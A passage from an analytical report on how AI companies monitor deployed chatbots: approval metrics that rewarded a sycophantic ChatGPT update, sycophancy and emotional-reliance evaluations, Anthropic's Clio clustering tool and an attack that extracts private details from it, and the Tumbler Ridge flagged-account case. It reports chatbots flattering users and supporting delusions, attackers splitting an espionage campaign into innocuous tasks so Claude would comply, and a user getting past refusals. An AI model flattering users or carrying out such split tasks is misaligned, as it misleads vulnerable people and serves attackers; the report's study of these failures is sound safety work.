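| Thumbs up for agreement | 9 of 10 | 54 of 60 |
| Thumbs up for correction | 45 of 90 | 20 of 40 |
| All thumbs up | 774 of 1,000 (77.4%) | 794 of 1,000 (79.4%) |

The new version agrees with six times as many false statements as the old one, and its approval rate rises by two percentage points. The rise is the product of three numbers: the share of users who state something false, the increase in how often the model agrees with them, and the increase in approval when it agrees rather than disagrees.

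0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

As long as people prefer agreement to correction, a more sycophantic model will get more approval. The new version could even be slightly worse at ordinary questions, with approval on those falling from 80% to 79%, and still have a higher overall approval rate, at 78.5%.

Neither of the statistical remedies for Claude's faults would help here. A larger sample would only make OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. Looking only at the affected subgroup, the 100 users with false beliefs, would make the new version seem even better, since their approval rises from 54% to 74%. The engineers need a measure that doesn't depend on approval, such as the first row of the table.

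The same overlap made the evidence for HH look stronger than it was. The good results from the offline evaluations and the A/B test seemed to confirm each other, even though the evaluations did not measure sycophancy and the A/B test could reward it. Of the four checks, only the expert testing was likely to reveal the problem.

Daily return, the other measure on which HH did well, has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. A company therefore can't take frequent use as proof of benefit, although the finding doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed these users, because unhappy people may use it more.

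Safety can also improve without any change in user approval. In a later post on recognising risk in sensitive conversations, OpenAI reported that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without its "safety summaries", a safeguard for conversations about self-harm and harm to others. A company that judged the safeguard only by user preference would have had no reason to keep it.

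### Monitoring or complaints

OpenAI reversed the update within five days, whereas Anthropic took about a month to begin fixing its misrouted requests. OpenAI attributes the reversal to its monitoring of usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", but does not say which was decisive.

User complaints probably did the most to prompt the rollback, and they began as soon as HH came out. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was supporting delusions and destructive ideas. HH had scored better on both ratings and usage in the A/B test, and OpenAI has not reported that either worsened after the release. They may have worsened once the novelty wore off, since the company's first explanation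 blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback". Monitoring still mattered, because staff were reading the complaints over a weekend and had an older version ready to restore.

Complaints work well for conspicuous faults, because an engineer can be persuaded by a single screenshot of absurd praise, without any statistics. But users who believe the praise have no reason to complain. In March, before HH existed, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

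The quick reversal therefore removed only the difference between HH and GG. GPT-4o remained the default until August. By November, *The New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Three of those people died. The reporting can't establish how many of the crises were caused by sycophancy.

OpenAI's account also omits the figures an outsider would need to judge the decision to release HH: the size and length of the A/B test, the margin by which users preferred HH, and the number of testers who objected. The cause is not fully settled. In its "early assessment", OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including those to memory and training data, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked.

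### How OpenAI measures these harms now

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks good. Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the sycophantic update, HH. The company also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

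Commercial pressure still favours the old measures. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end.

Since then, OpenAI has published figures for sycophancy and emotional reliance, mostly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. By emotional reliance, it means signs of an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

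| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed messages (lower is better) | GPT-4o: 0.145 | GPT-5, standard version: 0.052 |
| Acceptable answers on emotional reliance, difficult test conversations | GPT-5 of August 2025: 50.7% | GPT-5 of October 2025: 97.6% |
| Acceptable answers on emotional reliance, simulated users | GPT-5.3 Instant: 99.5% | GPT-5.5 Instant: 96.3% |

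The sycophancy scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. An A/B test can thus reveal a change in sycophancy if someone grades the answers for it.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, and has not disclosed whether the same grader produced the results. Training against sycophancy is safer than rewarding approval because it targets the harm directly, but a model may still learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such training could make sycophancy subtler and therefore more dangerous in the long term, though it accepts that the immediate reduction is a large improvement.

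OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version of GPT-5, released before the test existed, failed on about half its answers. The pass rate later rose to 97.6%, but this probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and a new model tends to do better on examples chosen because an old model failed them.

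OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in real traffic, the October version gave about 80% fewer unsatisfactory answers on emotional reliance than the August version. Clinicians who compared 507 answers found that the October version gave 42% fewer undesired ones than GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time in reviews of this kind. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened attachment. That group is too small to have much effect on an average approval rate.

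The newer tests use simulated users who respond to what the model writes, so that problems can develop over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that unacceptable answers on emotional reliance rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. The company did not consider the rise statistically significant, and trials with real users had shown no increase. It released the model and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on a related model, TheZvi objects that these tests measure only whether an answer broke OpenAI's policy. An answer can, for example, comply with the policy on emotional reliance and still praise a hopeless business plan.

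Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also estimated how often the model would misbehave in real use. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used software to label the results. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that unacceptable answers on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When OpenAI tried the method on the previous model, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. The forecast does not depend on whether users liked the answers. But the old model wrote the earlier part of each conversation, so the method can't show how a more flattering model would change a user's behaviour over several weeks.

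OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a further improvement on emotional reliance over GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. The cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't tell from them how either model would have scored on a sycophancy test, which OpenAI lacked in April 2025.

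## Searching stored Claude conversations for unknown misuse

A misuse classifier can detect only categories that somebody chose in advance. OpenAI had a similar problem with its April 2025 update, whose sycophancy it missed partly because it had no test for it. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for finding misuse that nobody had anticipated (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). Clio uses language models to group similar stored Claude conversations, so that staff can look through a list of topics instead of reading the conversations. Anthropic also uses the tool to study what people do with Claude, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights.

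### From conversations to clusters

Clio works in five steps.

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku in the original version, reads each conversation in a sample and summarises the user's request, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with provisional centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the process until the clusters settle.
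4. A larger model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and a short description. It also arranges the clusters, of which there may be thousands, under broader headings.
5. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. A model acting as a privacy auditor then removes any cluster whose description could identify a person or a small group.

By Anthropic's estimate, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

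When Anthropic searches for misuse, it leaves out the fifth step because it may need to find a small group. A few authorised staff can trace a suspicious cluster back to its accounts and read conversations that break the rules. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but this applies only to research on general patterns of use.

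### Ten requests a week from 3,000 accounts

Suppose someone runs 3,000 automated accounts to fill websites with advertising for garden sheds. Each account sends Claude ten requests a week for search keywords, worded differently each time. A classifier finds nothing wrong with any request, and ten a week is too few to cross a threshold for unusual activity.

The table shows three of these requests and two from ordinary users. To keep the vectors readable, each has only two numbers, one for how much the request concerns sheds and one for how much it concerns marketing. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have such a simple meaning.

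| Sender | Request | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Give me 20 search terms for cheap garden sheds | (0.9, 0.8) |
| Network | What do people google before they buy a shed? | (0.8, 0.9) |
| Network | Which keywords should a shed shop use? | (0.9, 0.9) |
| Ordinary user | How do I stop my shed roof leaking? | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Ordinary user | Write a headline for my bakery's advert | (0.1, 0.8) |

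The distance between the request for search terms and the question about googling is

√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14.

The leaking roof is 0.7 away from the search terms and the bakery is 0.8 away, so the network's requests end up in one cluster. A search for identical phrases would not have connected them.

If Claude handled 10 million conversations that week and Clio sampled 1% of them, the sample would contain about 300 of the network's 30,000 conversations, from about 287 accounts. An analyst who expected a handful of people to ask about marketing sheds would notice a cluster of 300. She could then check the account records and might find that all the accounts had been created in the same fortnight.

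She would probably miss a network of 30 accounts. About three of its conversations would be in the sample, and because k-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, it would group them under a broader topic such as online advertising.

### How Anthropic tested Clio

Tamkin and colleagues checked individual steps by hand and tested the whole process on invented conversations whose topics they knew.

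| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting ordinary conversations by topic | 19,476 invented conversations on 20 topics, in 15 languages | 94% under the right topic (5% by guessing) |
| Sorting harmful conversations by topic | 19,488 invented conversations on 18 topics | 84% under the right topic |
| Human review of summaries | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful | 96% accurate |
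| Human review of clusters | 5,904 conversations in 183 clusters | About 3% did not clearly belong |
| Comparison with existing classifiers | 500,000 real conversations | Correlation of 0.71 |

The 94% is weak evidence that Clio can find hidden misuse. Each topic made up about 5% of the test data, whereas the shed network made up 0.3% of its week's traffic. The researchers also gave Clio the list of 20 topics for the final sorting, so the test measured how well it sorts conversations into known topics, not whether it can discover an unexpected one. When Clio chose its own headings, most were sensible, but it grouped many geopolitics questions with technology troubleshooting.

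Accuracy was lower on harmful topics, which matter most in a search for misuse. Anthropic blames this partly on Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the invented conversations. The human review partly supports that explanation, since reviewers found 98% of the summaries of real flagged conversations accurate, compared with 93% for randomly chosen conversations.

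Claude rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The disagreements helped Anthropic find faults in its classifiers, which had flagged job applications, harmless programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had also often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked Claude to translate it.

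This comparison treats Claude's rating as the truth. On the 200 conversations that people also rated, Claude's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs, so Claude's rating is a reasonable guide. But the comparison can't reveal misuse that both Claude and the classifiers overlook.

Clio also found real misuse. In one large cluster, many accounts requested search keywords on the same topic, much like the shed network. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to obtain sexual role-play. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed all of these accounts. In a spring 2025 report on malicious uses of Claude, Anthropic credited Clio, among other methods, with helping staff investigate cases including an operation with more than 100 fake social media accounts.

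These cases show that clustering can expose coordinated misuse that looks harmless one conversation at a time, but not how reliably it does so. Anthropic did not publish how long the accounts in the Clio paper's cases had been active, or how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay or the precision.

### Unusual but harmless

Security researchers had reasons to doubt that this kind of search would work. In 2010, in *Outside the Closed World*, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used machine learning to detect anomalies on their networks, despite years of research. One reason they gave was that unusual activity is not necessarily malicious. They also argued that machine learning is better at recognising activity similar to its training examples than at finding meaningful exceptions.

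Chatbot conversations support Sommer and Paxson's argument. People ask Claude to interpret dreams, run fantasy adventures and model traffic flow, all of which may be rare and harmless. The network that Clio caught was making an ordinary request, which was suspicious only because so many accounts made it. Clio avoids part of Sommer and Paxson's objection because it looks for similar conversations rather than unusual ones. It therefore can't find a lone offender, and Tamkin and colleagues accept that it is not useful for identifying a single example of extreme misuse.

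Sommer and Paxson also stressed how much harm errors can do. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false intrusion alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be disastrous. At a chatbot company, a false alarm may also lead staff to read an innocent user's conversation or close the account. A larger share of alarms are false when the misuse is rare, as the Tumbler Ridge case shows.

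Clio lets one analyst judge hundreds of conversations together, which saves work but means a single mistake can harm more users. If 3% of the conversations in the shed cluster didn't belong there, banning every account in it would affect about nine innocent users. Anthropic therefore takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster titles often overstate harm, partly because Clio's instructions favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. A title may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", for example. Such exaggeration does limited damage in a search for misuse, as long as staff check the conversations before acting, but it makes the size of a cluster a poor measure of how common a harm is.

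Sommer and Paxson added that normal traffic varies so much, even within a single network, that engineers struggle to establish a baseline. Conversations probably vary more. An election, an exam season or a new Claude feature can produce a large cluster within days. The clustering adds variation too, because two runs on the same data give different clusters. If a cluster doubles in a week, it may contain a growing fraud, or k-means may have divided similar conversations differently.

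Anthropic recommends counting conversations in fixed categories and using clusters only to see what each category contains. That gives a more stable baseline, but someone has to define the categories first, so there is no baseline for misuse that nobody has found yet.

### Leaks through cluster descriptions

A cluster's description may reveal what one person wrote. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 conversations, the privacy auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. However, at 100 conversations per cluster, there would be only about 50 descriptions, and finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 6%.

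In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves. In each trial, they mixed 1,000 public conversations with an invented one about a patient's illness. They then planted more conversations, designed to join the patient's cluster and make the models disclose the illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, sex and one symptom.

With Claude models running the copy, the attacker named the right illness in up to 39% of trials, compared with 22% when guessing from the known facts alone. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description revealed the illness, answered in 17% of trials and was always right. Larger samples gave more protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious method worked in 26% of trials with 1,000 conversations and in 2% with 100,000.

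The privacy auditor rejected none of the 163 revealing descriptions that the attack produced across four model families. In Anthropic's own test, it had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 examples. The private details it had to detect included names and addresses, but a combination of age, sex and symptoms can identify a patient without such details.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on the real service. An outsider doesn't know when a study will take place, and both the planted conversations and the target's would have to be included in the random sample. If Clio samples 1% of traffic, an attack on a single conversation has a 99% chance of failing because that conversation isn't sampled.

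The risk has become more important because Anthropic now shares Clio's results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the resulting clusters and failed. Their audit doesn't settle the dispute, because they worked with finished clusters and could not plant conversations. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a researcher involved in a study, or an acquaintance, might know enough about it to do so.

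Google researchers proposed a stricter method. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a similar system with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one conversation can affect the published result:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the system, x and x′ are datasets that differ by one conversation, and E is any set of possible results. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, adding or removing a conversation can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

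Urania adds random noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone. Since that model isn't given any conversations, it can't copy a secret out of one. The system's total ε is the sum of the ε values of the three noisy steps.

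Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania. They set ε at 25, which is far too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee, but with Claude models only 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. Urania's noise had added unrelated illnesses to some descriptions.

The protection makes the results less complete. Annamalai and colleagues point out that Urania covers fewer topics. Evaluators nevertheless preferred its summaries to those of a system without the guarantee, according to *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), for which Google applied Urania to conversations about making and editing images. Researchers are still looking for better methods, and *SHIP* (2026) compares a newer system with others, including Urania.

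When searching for misuse, lost topics matter more than well-written summaries because one of those topics may be a new kind of fraud. Differential privacy also hides small groups by design and can't point investigators to individual accounts. It can protect a company's published statistics, but the company still needs a less private search to enforce its rules.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

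In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign using Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its staff spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as they identified them and notifying affected organisations. The company published its findings on 13 November and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the group had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had sometimes succeeded.

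The attackers posed as security testers and split their work into small tasks so that Claude would treat each one as legitimate. The shed network's requests also looked harmless separately, but they all concerned the same topic. Clio might scatter an espionage campaign's tasks among many ordinary programming clusters, so an investigator would have to group the requests by account and time rather than by topic to see the connection. Anthropic said it discovered the campaign because the activity was sustained, but did not disclose which check first flagged it.

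Outsiders can't calculate the detection delay, because Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date. They can verify little else, because the company named no victims and released no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' machines, that other organisations could have looked for in their own logs. *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. That figure depends on how Anthropic counted the steps in logs that outsiders can't inspect.

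Later descriptions of the campaign add little independent confirmation. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, uses the more cautious wording "likely China nexus" for the culprit, but appears to be based on Anthropic's account.

Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. In Malpedia, a catalogue of malware research, the page *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists 37 labels like GTG-1002 for the company's September 2026 misuse report. The longer list could reflect more misuse, better detection or fuller reporting, and only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could tell which.

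## The ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent intentions. OpenAI's existing check for this category of misuse caught the account, whereas Anthropic built Clio to find misuse that nobody had described. OpenAI staff reviewed the account and banned its owner, Jesse Van Rootselaar, without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 in British Columbia, Canada.

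### From the flag to the attack

OpenAI has confirmed only the outline of these events. Its main statement is a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. In it, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that staff had reviewed the ChatGPT account for violations of the company's rules and for possible referral to the police. *The Wall Street Journal* had first reported the story six days earlier, using anonymous sources. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, a local summary of that report, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence, and the posts alarmed staff. Lawsuits have since added allegations that no court has tested.

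| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the account; staff review it and ban it | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | Staff consider telling the police and decide against it | OpenAI |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees join the debate | *The Wall Street Journal*, from anonymous sources |
| June 2025 | Investigators find a credible threat and recommend telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overrules them | Lawsuits; OpenAI denies that public relations played any part |
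| After the ban | Van Rootselaar uses a second account | OpenAI |
| 10 February 2026 | Van Rootselaar kills her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and a member of staff at the secondary school | Police |
| After the attack | OpenAI gives the police information about both accounts | OpenAI; the police confirm that it contacted them |

The allegation about public relations comes from 30 lawsuits that people present at the shooting filed on 2 September 2026. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes one complaint that blames Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, or someone under him. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Lehane had no part in the decision and that the investigators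 report to Kwon himself. The denial that Bond quotes covers who decided and why, but not whether the investigators recommended telling the police.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but O'Leary acknowledged that the company discovered the second account only after the killer's name became public. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Mark Follman of the magazine *Mother Jones*, who had read large parts of the history of both accounts. Follman found long violent fantasies and discussions of weapons. He reported that the user had got past some of ChatGPT's refusals and was still using it on the day of the attack.

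OpenAI has not told Follman whether its software ever flagged the second account. If the software didn't flag it, the classifier or its threshold was at fault. If it did, the failure was in the review or in what staff did afterwards.

Monitoring the amount of use would not have helped, because the shooter's use fell as it would for a customer losing interest in the product. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers told the court the shooter sent about 30 messages a day on average from January to October 2025, and about three a day from November.

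### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that in June 2025, OpenAI referred a user to the police only if the case involved an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". If a user describes shootings in alarming detail but names no place or date, the risk may seem credible but not imminent. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who had correctly guessed that Van Rootselaar would kill someone might have decided that the risk was not yet imminent.

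OpenAI changed its criteria between the ban and O'Leary's letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and reviewers can refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the account today, it would refer it under the new criteria. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The formal test has therefore hardly changed, but the company now accepts less evidence that a case meets it.

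Outsiders can't check OpenAI's claim that it would now refer the account, because the company has not published the messages its reviewers read. OpenAI also made the claim knowing how the case had ended. A fairer test would give the new criteria to reviewers who don't know the outcome, mix the June 2025 messages in with other flagged conversations, and count how many cases the reviewers refer. If they referred Van Rootselaar's account along with half of the others, the new threshold would be too low to be much use to the police.

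After receiving O'Leary's letter, Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. Osman (2026) reported in March that Solomon had made a similar request, asking Sam Altman to reassess every message flagged in the past year for possible referral to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and that Altman had told him such reassessments were already under way. The number of old cases OpenAI would now refer would show how far it had lowered its referral threshold.

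### Why most flags are false

Any check for something very rare produces mostly false flags. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and it applies equally to detecting threats of violence. The numbers here are invented because OpenAI has not published its own.

Suppose a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 1,000 are planning violence. An automated check catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

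Real cases flagged: 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

Harmless users flagged: 0.001 × 999,999,000 ≈ 1,000,000

Precision: 950 / (950 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.095%

Only about one flag in 1,050 points to a dangerous user. Someone who hears that the check catches 95% of dangerous users and wrongly flags only one harmless user in 1,000 may conclude that a flagged user is almost certainly dangerous. This mistake, called the base-rate fallacy, comes from confusing the chance that the check will flag a dangerous user (95%) with the chance that a flagged user is dangerous (less than 0.1%).

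Even a check that caught all 1,000 dangerous users would raise precision only from 0.095% to 0.1%. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, would raise precision to 8.7%. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate, more than the share of intrusions caught, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. But a company that lowers this rate only by raising the classifier's threshold will also miss more real cases, because a novelist's murder scene may get a higher score than a terse remark by someone with a gun.

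The fallacy is hard to avoid after an attack, because the public already knows who the killer is when it learns of the flag, so the flag looks like an obvious warning. A reviewer has to pick out the future killer from everyone whose account was flagged.

### What human review adds and costs

According to its April post, OpenAI has trained reviewers check automated flags before it refers a case to the police. They read the flagged messages along with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or ask for a closer look. A limited number of cases then get a more detailed investigation, using structured criteria to assess the risk.

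Suppose the reviewers pass 90% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones to the investigators, who refer to the police 80% of the real cases and 1% of the harmless ones they receive.

| Stage | Planning violence | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the automated check | 950 | about 1,000,000 | 0.095% |
| After human review | 855 | about 10,000 | 7.9% |
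| After investigation | 684 | about 100 | 87% |

Most of the people the company now reports are dangerous, but it has missed 316 of the 1,000 dangerous people. The automated check missed 50. Human reviewers and investigators dismissed the other 266 after reading their messages, as OpenAI's staff did in June 2025 when they decided Van Rootselaar's account did not meet the threshold for referral.

The reviews also take time and intrude on users' privacy. At ten minutes a flag, reviewing a million flags takes about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. Each reviewer would see a real case about once a month, and one who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time. A company therefore can't judge its reviewers by how often they are right. It could instead test them by mixing in invented cases whose correct answers it knows. Strangers would also read the conversations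 of a million harmless people, some of whom were writing crime fiction or describing violence they had suffered.

The table is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers filter out 99% of the software's mistakes. Reviewers and the classifier judge the same words, so a message that misleads the classifier may also mislead the reviewer. Reviewers do better when they have information that the classifier lacked, some of which is held outside the company. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had dealt with Van Rootselaar several times and had detained her under the Mental Health Act more than once, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports.

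Such records change the base rate. Suppose one in 1,000 of the people the police already know for a particular reason is planning violence, rather than one in a million. Among 100,000 such people, the same automated check would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 100, so almost half of the people flagged would be planning violence. This is a good reason to let the police see uncertain cases, although most people they meet in a mental health crisis never attack anyone. The police would have to be able to match an account to a person, which would give them access to private conversations before anyone knows whether the threat is real.

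A company also has trouble measuring how well it handles threats. If it bans a user who never attacks anyone, it can't tell whether the ban prevented an attack, the user lost interest or the threat was never serious. It may learn of its mistakes only when it recognizes an attacker's name in the news.

### Whether the law should require reports

On 24 February 2026, Canadian ministers questioned OpenAI's leaders in Ottawa. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Solomon's conclusion that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its approach quickly. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police.

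Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes a lower threshold for reports. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose harmless people to police investigations "or worse". He also sees no clear limit to such reporting, since technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots. OpenAI warned that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families.

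In the invented example, if the law set a lower threshold and required a report on every case that passed the first human review, the police would receive about 10,900 reports instead of about 780. The additional reports would concern 171 people who were planning violence and 9,900 who were not, or about 58 who were not for every one who was.

Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on what the police can do with a report. Say that an attack is A times as bad as a needless police inquiry, and that the police stop a share s of the attackers reported to them. A report then does more good than harm if the probability that the user is planning an attack is greater than

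1 / (1 + s × A).

If A is 1,000 and the police stop one attacker in ten, the probability has to exceed about 1% to justify a report. The additional reports have a precision of 1.7%, so they would be justified. If the police stop only one in twenty, the threshold rises to about 2%, and the reports would not be justified. People who disagree about mandatory reporting may therefore disagree more about s than about privacy, and nobody has measured s for reports from chatbot companies. The Tumbler Ridge case gives little help in estimating it. The police already knew Van Rootselaar and could not prevent the attack, but they did not know what she had written to ChatGPT.

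Base rates also do less to excuse OpenAI's decision than they may seem to, because they only explain why a company can't report every automated flag. If *The Wall Street Journal* is right that about a dozen employees debated the account, it had already been singled out from the many automated flags. If the plaintiffs are right that trained investigators found the threat credible, it had also passed the stages that remove most false flags. Geist thinks that OpenAI's approach sounds reasonable and that people should judge the company by whether it followed a sound process, which the lawsuits allege it did not.

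Users, however, have objected to such reporting. Al-Sibai describes their anger when OpenAI disclosed that its staff might report threatening conversations to the police. A company may lose customers who have done nothing wrong if it reports more often, or have to explain itself after an attack if it reports less. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies should not make this choice alone, since the people who check the safety systems also profit from the product.

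### Referral numbers and Canada's bill

Geist proposes that the law require companies to disclose their thresholds and publish yearly totals of what they report to the authorities. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals, but OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for January to June 2026 has no figure for threats of violence that the company reported on its own initiative. The page lists 126,597 reports about child exploitation and 28 emergency requests from governments for data. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten such requests for the previous six months. Authorities initiate these requests, so they don't show how often OpenAI contacts the police first.

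The total number of referrals would still not be enough to judge the threshold. Outsiders would also need to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many of those accounts staff reviewed, and how many referrals the police found worth pursuing. The share of referrals worth pursuing would give a rough estimate of precision. Nobody can estimate the share of cases missed in the same way, because most missed cases never come to light.

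On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced the Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34), which covers chatbots as well as social media. Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots* reports that the bill would require chatbot services to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crisis situations, which is close to what Geist recommended. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law and could carry out audits and inspections, order companies to comply and fine them. An inspector could compare a company's published threshold with its decisions on real cases, including the ones it did not report.

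### The lawsuits and the sealed conversations

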